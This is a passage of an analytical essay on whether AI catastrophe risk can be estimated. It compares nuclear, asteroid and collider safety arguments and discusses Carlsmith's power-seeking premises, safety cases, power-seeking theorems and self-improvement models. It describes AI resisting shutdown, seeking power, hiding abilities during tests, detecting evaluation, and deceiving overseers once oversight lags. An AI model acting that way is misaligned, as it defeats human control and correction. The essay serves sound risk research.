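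Engineers can test nuclear missiles with dummy warheads and measure how often a border detector picks up radioactive material. Such facts are hard to combine mainly because an enemy, unlike a reactor pump, may respond to better defences by changing where or how he attacks. A better detector can also backfire if it raises so many false alarms that the guards switch it off. Analysts therefore have to make assumptions about what other people want and know, and the committee considered unidentified assumptions a serious source of error.

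It called the policy relevance of estimating the overall risk "unclear", but suggested that comparisons between options could be more useful and easier to explain. For example, an engineer who doubts every number in a reactor's fault tree can still be fairly confident that a second power supply would do more good than a third pump. This works only if the doubtful parts of the analysis affect both options in roughly the same way.

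The follow-up study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found that few people in the US government were assessing the overall risk. One exception was US Strategic Command, which had a tool for judging whether deterrence might fail, but the tool did not cover accidental launches. The Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions left out political, economic and social effects, partly because nobody had formally required them. Officials also relied heavily on intelligence reports, although the intelligence agencies do not analyse how adversaries would interact with American plans. Many of these gaps came from how the work was organised, and reorganising it could close them.

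Scouras reached a similar conclusion in *Reflections*, after editing a book that applied case studies, expert judgement, risk assessment and complex-systems theory to the same question. Each method contributed something, but none could "do the job by itself".

### Asteroids and the law that connects small with large

Nobody has seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth, yet astronomers can estimate how often it happens. They observe many small impacts, because sensors pick up the fireballs that metre-sized rocks make in the atmosphere. They also know roughly how the number of asteroids falls with size, since collisions between large ones leave a few big pieces and very many small ones. Over a limited range, the yearly number of impacts by objects of at least diameter D approximately follows a power law,

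$$N(D) = N(D_0) \left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

If, to use round figures, an object at least 10 metres wide arrives once in ten years and b is 2.7, then every tenfold increase in width makes impacts about 500 times rarer. Objects at least 100 metres wide would arrive about once in 5,000 years, and those at least a kilometre wide about once in 2.5 million years. If b were 2.3, the kilometre-wide objects would arrive about once in 400,000 years. The effect of a small error in the exponent grows with the distance of the extrapolation, much as the shape of the dose curve decided the result for Weinberg's mice.

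Astronomers also have evidence besides the exponent. Telescopes can count the large asteroids directly, and craters on the Moon record billions of years of impacts. These sources are largely independent of the fireballs, so an error in one should show up as a disagreement with the others. The experiment has in effect happened many times in nature, an argument that physicists also used about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. Once astronomers have tracked a particular asteroid for long enough, they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the coming decades without relying on an impact frequency.

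### What AI researchers have to work with

The forum post on the Reactor Safety Study concluded that the case has little relevance to AI because many people already worried about reactors, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few striking ones. The post is probably right that a record in reactor engineering is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict AI. But the strengths and weaknesses of the methods depended on the evidence available, and AI researchers can compare that evidence with their own.

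Some component data exist for AI systems. Developers surround a model with filters, monitors and access controls, and testers can measure how often each fails. Risk models for AI use these figures in chains of events like those in an event tree. But the model itself is not built from parts with decades of maintenance records, like pumps and valves, and its successor may behave differently. The National Academies note that statistical data remain valid only if the system has not changed. Failures may also have common causes. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same blind spot, so multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake made with the two pumps.

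Near misses with AI are also accumulating, and they help reveal weaknesses, as false alarms have in nuclear command. But to get a probability from them, someone would have to guess how close each incident came to catastrophe, as Kennedy did for the Cuban missile crisis. That guess would be harder for AI, because we know less about what an AI catastrophe would involve than Kennedy knew about nuclear war.

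AI researchers can plot how models' abilities grow, but they have no established law, like the one for asteroids, that connects those abilities, or the number of minor incidents, with the frequency of disasters. Nor do they have a record of past disasters, like the craters asteroids left, to check such a law against. AI also shares the feature that makes nuclear war hardest to assess, because attackers adapt to defences and some models can detect when they are being tested. An assessor of AI risk can therefore use the engineers' trees to find weak points and compare precautions, but has much less reason than the engineers had to trust the resulting risk estimate.

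## How much can a reasoned argument establish?

There are no past failures or disasters from advanced AI to count, so people who fear it have mostly argued from premises. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must also accept its conclusion. But nobody is certain of the premises about AI, so most of the dispute is about how likely each one is and how to combine those probabilities.

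### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the argument unusually explicit. It starts from the idea that intelligence has given humans great control over their surroundings, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". Carlsmith finds the common comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will design and train AI systems.

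His own argument is that a capable planner has a reason to seek power, because more resources and less interference usually help an agent do whatever it is trying to do. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim mathematically. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

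The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. As in an event tree, each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

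| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the work as well |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
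| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may have prompted a response |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still manage to correct the problem |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

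or about 5%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities greatly change this product. Adding ten percentage points to each (capping the last at 100%) raises the product to about 13%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could say confidently whether their own probability for the third premise is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found plausible, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says that even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

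In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. If the first two were certain, his earlier figures for the other four would give about 10%. Companies already sell software agents that make and carry out plans, which weakens one of his reasons for doubting the second premise.

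The individual premises are probably more useful than the overall estimate, since evidence can support or weaken each one separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reworked them for this purpose into claims such as "some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use."

### What multiplication can hide

A commenter in the forum thread *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called this "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith had the opposite doubt, because the argument seemed to him to describe "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. They seem to disagree about what to expect before hearing any argument, and the six premises do not settle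 that.

Another objection is that splitting an event into many stages makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. An analyst thinks that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each safeguard fails with probability 90%, and if it is easy, each fails with probability 10%. Considered alone, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying 50% by itself three times gives 12.5%. But the real probability is

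$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365.$$

Once one safeguard has failed, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance that the next one fails rises to 82%. If that fails too, the chance that the last one fails is 89%. The chance that all three fail is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%.

The forum post *the multiple stage fallacy* uses the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination as an example. Silver probably estimated Trump's chances in the later stages from his existing beliefs about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win every earlier stage. The post adds that even people who know to do this find it hard to change their minds enough about something still hypothetical.

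The number of premises can also affect the final probability. Many people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, but ten multiply to 35%, so an author can lower the final probability by splitting the same argument into more premises.

A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises are false. Someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% figure is therefore a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure covers only disasters that involve power-seeking by AI, so it excludes other existential risks from AI, such as people using AI to seize power.

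Despite these objections, shorter arguments are not necessarily better, because a person who estimates the probability of catastrophe in one step may forget how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith restated his case with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

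### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne asked instead how humanity could survive, and found four main ways. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. If neither happens, extremely powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any that would destroy it (oversight).

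They argue that each story has its own problem. AI is attracting a lot of talent and money, and even if superintelligence is impossible, millions of systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous. A ban would require every country and company to give up something it wants. AI systems may compete with humans for resources and resist human plans to control them. Oversight depends on things that can fail, such as human supervisors and shutdown switches.

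Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes oversight look especially hard. A 0.1% yearly chance of destruction would amount to 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly risk instead halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%, so the total depends heavily on whether safety methods improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance to fluctuate, with new abilities repeatedly getting ahead of the methods for controlling them. That is plausible, but they have no data to support a forecast about centuries of technology.

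They calculate a probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with invented characters who hold different views.

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
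| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Their own conclusion is that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", because the strong optimist is unreasonably confident. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also put the chance of survival through alignment or oversight, if neither happens, above 75% to keep the risk below 5%.

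This figure resembles Carlsmith's original estimate, but the two cover different risks, so neither confirms the other. Carlsmith's figure covers only power-seeking AI in the years to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, include terrorists using AI, and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction.

Listing survival stories shifts the burden of explanation onto sceptics. Someone who only has to criticise a story of disaster can call it speculative and stop there. If she has to say how humanity survives, she may find that her own story is speculative too. It is fair to ask this of someone who claims to be nearly certain of survival, but less fair to ask it of someone who doubts that anyone can estimate the chances.

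The calculation is also open to the same criticisms as Carlsmith's. Destruction still requires several failures, so the estimate will be too low if people imagine each failure without raising the probability of the next one enough. Adding another way to survive also lowers the estimate. A fifth story with a 50% chance would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues mention some candidates, including a standoff among misaligned systems that keeps any of them from destroying humanity, but treat most as special cases of alignment or oversight.

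### Replacing numbers with ranges

Since nobody knows the exact probability of each premise, an analyst can use a range of values for each one. Bates took this approach in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The essay's best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%. But Bates mainly argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about such probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

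The three safeguards show how this can happen. Suppose each one is either weak, with a 90% chance of failing, or strong, with a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, and the analyst cannot tell which. There are eight equally likely combinations. In one, every safeguard is weak and the risk is 73%. In three, the risk is about 8%, and in the other four it is below 1%. The average risk is 12.5%, although in half of the combinations the risk is less than a tenth of that.

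One objection is that people who must act before they know which world they live in should use the average risk across the possible worlds. If one of eight identical boxes contains a bomb, someone who has to open one faces a one-in-eight chance of picking it, even though most of the boxes are safe. A low typical risk matters more to someone who can first find out which world she is in, and it is a good reason to fund research that would tell her.

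The result also depends on whether the uncertainties are linked. If AI is either hard or easy to control, as in the earlier version of the example, the safeguards are either all weak or all strong. The average risk then rises to 36.5%, and half of the possible worlds have a risk of 73%. Carlsmith also tried sampling from ranges, which narrowed the spread of his results a little, but he warned that it missed certain kinds of correlation.

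The ranges are also hard to interpret. A range for the failure rate of a pump can describe real differences between pumps, whereas a range for the probability that alignment is hard describes one person's uncertainty about a single fact. It is less clear what it would mean for that probability to "really" be 3%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument has the right structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens to a risk estimate if the argument behind it might be flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that people need is

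$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. She also thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

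Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes in an argument into those in the theory, the model and the calculation.

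Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

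The same division gives a formula for the chance that an argument is sound. If T means that the theories are adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

The probability that the model is right depends on the theory, since a bad theory usually produces a bad model, but errors in arithmetic can occur even if the theory is right.

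Calculation errors also occur in work on AI risk. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives each survival story a 5% to 25% chance should put the risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, but it was in a four-step calculation that anyone could check by hand.

How much this matters depends on the size of the estimate. The table applies the formula to different cases. The first row is the example from Ord and colleagues, and the inputs in the other rows are only illustrations.

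| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.01%, the strong optimist's figure | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5%, Carlsmith's original figure | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |

An estimate of a tiny risk can be wrong by a factor of a thousand even if the argument behind it is probably sound. Allowing for a possible flaw nearly always raises the estimate, since almost any other figure would be higher. An estimate of a moderate risk hardly changes if the chance of a flaw is small. For an argument as uncertain as Carlsmith's, that chance is probably not small, but allowing for it still changes the estimate only by a factor of two or three, up or down.

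The hardest term to estimate is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. For AI, it depends on how dangerous someone would believe AI to be without Carlsmith's premises, and he and the forum commenter started with different beliefs about that. The formula shows that this belief matters, but not what it should be.

Ord and colleagues answer two objections to their argument. The first is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. The second is that their argument might itself be flawed. They reply that even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimated risk to about one in ten million.

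### The case for the colliders

When some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, physicists had to argue about a catastrophe they could not safely test. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The main reply, as with asteroids, relied on evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon is still there. But anything they made would fly off at high speed, whereas a collider could leave a slow clump behind. Physicists therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any dangerous clumps made there would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in new stars, which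 they would destroy. In a 1999 paper, physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

That argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the paper reported. The paper's calculation also depended on which interactions would produce the clumps and how stable the clumps would be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes a second team's upper limits on the risk from a ten-year run, which ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000 across three cases.

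The argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. So the collider was probably even safer than the original paper implied, but its operators had relied on a flawed argument without knowing it.

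The safety argument for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report said that such black holes would evaporate at once. But no one had observed such evaporation, and a year later a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned another analysis, which appeared in 2008.

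In the new analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so any dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If that was wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

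They still thought the analysis insufficient. If society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and the analysis had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given a wrong analysis would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument that it was that low. The collider has run safely since, but it very probably would have done so even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

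Johnson suspects that physicists had settled on their conclusion beforehand. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Nearly every expert on the question also had some connection with the collider. A conclusion that survives several changes of argument may be robust, or its defenders may never have been willing to give it up. The layered analysis is some evidence that this conclusion is robust, while Ellis's remark is evidence that its defenders would not have abandoned it.

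Carlsmith has the opposite problem. He notes that the people he most often discusses AI risk with, many of them friends and colleagues, are heavily selected for being worried about it. Johnson advises judges to look at who made an argument and how simple it is, because each judgement call in a long chain gives bias another chance to affect the result. That advice seems useful in both cases. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, written about the Brookhaven collider, supports having a second team attack the safety argument. It calls even a one in a million chance of error "far from negligible" when a global catastrophe is at stake.

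### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In nuclear power, railways and offshore oil, engineers often have to write one before they may operate a system. They start with a main claim, such as that a railway signal will not cause a collision, and break it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test, a calculation or a stated assumption. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument.

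A developer could make a safety case for an AI model by arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try, or that the controls around it would stop it. These reasons address the abilities, tendencies and opportunities that would together make loss of control possible. The case is stronger if the reasons are independent, as with the layers of the black-hole argument. But a model that could hide its abilities during tests might also hide its intentions, and then the first two reasons would fail together.

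A safety case makes a much narrower claim than Carlsmith's argument. It concerns one model in one setting over a limited time, so testers can check more of its parts. It also requires the developer to show that the system is safe, whereas a general argument for AI risk leaves critics to show that AI is dangerous. But developers usually want to release their models, which gives them a motive to overlook weak steps. Independent reviewers are therefore as important here as they were for the colliders.

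Even a good safety case only estimates the probability of harm on the assumption that its argument is sound. A developer who claims that the risk is one in a billion therefore has to show that her argument is almost certainly free of serious mistakes, and the frequency of mistakes in scientific papers suggests that hardly anyone can. A claim of one in a hundred is easier to defend but would reassure fewer people.

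## What can a formal model show?

Carlsmith put probabilities on his six premises, but he supported each one with prose. In a formal model, a researcher states her assumptions mathematically and derives the conclusion from them, so a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one assumption. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that nobody had done this for AI catastrophe. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces his remarks. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world was supposed to end, and after 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". Researchers on COVID and climate change, he said, have models that anyone can inspect and that they test against data.

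Cowen had made a more specific request that April on his blog, Marginal Revolution. His post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* responded to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted a model with two ingredients that he thought Hendrycks had neglected. The first is that people will keep and recommend AIs that please them, so selection should favour those AIs, at least initially. The second is that people can reward AIs according to results, as employers do with staff they cannot watch all day.

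Some people replied that models already existed. One commenter on the forum post named Carlsmith's, though he doubted that Cowen would like it. Economists had also written about the subject before Cowen complained. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that takes resources from people because its only goal is to make paperclips. In one version, the AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with goals of their own. It then has the same problem as its makers, because a specialist that is good at gaining power could use that power against it.

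Others thought Cowen was asking for the wrong thing. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* imagined going back ten million years to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. A modeller would have had to speculate, without any data suggesting it, that the chimpanzees' descendants might invent weapons.

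A more hostile commenter on the original post dismissed any mathematical model at this stage as "pretense of knowledge", since nobody knows where the technology will lead or what an AGI would want. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, and then much worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The commenter sent it to Cowen, and both agreed that it was not actual evidence.

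Cowen wanted people to state their assumptions openly and to test the results against data. Anyone with some mathematics can do the first. The sloth example is a good reason to think nobody can test a model of the whole catastrophe, but researchers may still be able to test a model of one part of it. A model can also be useful without forecasting anything, if it shows what an argument needs to work.

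### Why most goals might favour staying switched on

Carlsmith's argument relies on the claim that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Sceptics have replied that this claim projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Turner and colleagues use a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite list of possible world states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number representing how desirable it is for the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They assume that the agent can always observe which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. For their main theorem, they also assume that the agent maximizes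 only its average reward in the long run, so rewards on the way to where it ends up don't affect its choices.

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right branch leads to a choice between two end states, B and C. If the rewards for the three end states are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best end state is therefore on the right two times in three. If A means that the agent is switched off, and B and C are two things it could do while running, then staying on is better for two-thirds of random goals. With n end states on the right, the share is n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for a thousand.

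The proof does not need random numbers. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and in four of those the largest is on the right. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of shuffling. Roughly, their theorem applies when the end states on one branch include a copy of those on another, with the same structure but different labels. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

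Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, so in many environments most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who meets a ghost goes to one "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

Turner and colleagues also give a formal definition of power, as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

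$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards when the reward function is R. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and averages the result over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers. (This equals the right branch's chance of winning, because a random number between 0 and 1 falls below any given value in that range with a probability equal to the value.)

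This definition equates power with keeping options open. It does not imply that an agent gains power at anyone else's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when this happens. They also expect their conclusions to hold for trained systems whose policies are not optimal, but they have not proved this.

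In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner withdrew some of his language after finding that one relationship he had shown in an earlier version of the work was partly circular. Both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. This circularity would probably have been harder to notice in prose.

### But nobody chooses goals at random

AI developers do not shuffle rewards among states and then train a system on the result. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". People want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues had conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one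 that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The two-branch example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that designers want an agent to accept shutdown, that they succeed with probability q, and that the agent otherwise ends up with a random goal. The probability that it prefers to stay on is

$$(1-q)\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With a thousand end states, the probability that an agent prefers to stay on is almost exactly 1 − q, where q is the probability that its designers succeed. If designers succeed 99 times in 100, about one agent in 100 will prefer to stay on. The theorem gives the fraction n/(n + 1), but the dispute is about q, which only evidence about training can establish.

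One reply is that a system can behave well throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such things happen but objects that many of the examples come from very simple systems and that none involves a goal close to one that would lead to catastrophe. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

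That conversation is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity, because a system can understand a moral objection without acting on it. But the keys and chests are not strong evidence about advanced systems either, and Thorstad is right that people who make the argument have to show that such failures would become catastrophic.

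He also distinguishes between power being useful for a goal and an agent pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the theorem's framework, these scruples would be part of the reward function, so his example again raises the question of which reward functions training produces.

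In a forum discussion, Elstner agrees that Turner's theorems concern what happens when someone picks an agent from a large collection, and do not show that a particular agent will probably seek power. He points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards individual trained agents. Such work requires an assumption about which goals training leaves open, and that assumption is at least closer to something experimenters could check.

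The theorems refute one simple reassurance, that a machine would have no reason to avoid shutdown unless somebody gave it a survival instinct. They don't show how often developers will fail to remove such a reason in training.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

Many arguments for catastrophe also assume that AI systems will improve themselves quickly enough to overtake everyone else. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* offered $300 for an explicit model of this, and gave two examples to show that feedback alone doesn't guarantee such rapid growth. In the game Factorio, mining machines produce ore that the player can use to build more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A program that uses an optimising compiler (software that makes other software run more efficiently) may keep getting better at finding improvements to itself, but nobody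 expects runaway growth, because the returns diminish more quickly than in Factorio.

A model with two equations shows what this means. Let R be all the research that anyone has put into AI software so far, and let S be the quality of the software:

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S.$$

In the left-hand equation, doubling R, the total of all past research, multiplies software quality by 2 to the power r. The right-hand equation assumes that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does it twice as fast. The work needed to double R is proportional to R, and the speed of that work is proportional to R to the power r, so the time needed is proportional to R to the power 1 − r. Each doubling therefore takes 2 to the power 1 − r times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

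| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model does not specify when. If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last, even though machines do all the research, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

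Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a more detailed version. These nine economists ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

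$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The fraction is the return to research, which corresponds to r. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last term is how much capability increases with efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and find that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.

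The middle term is how much each additional point of capability adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, this term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

To see how close the industry is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to be roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not strong enough yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

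They also say they have "almost no evidence" for the middle term. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and probably too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

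The return to research is also uncertain. The table below lists some estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the other two columns show what each estimate would imply if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
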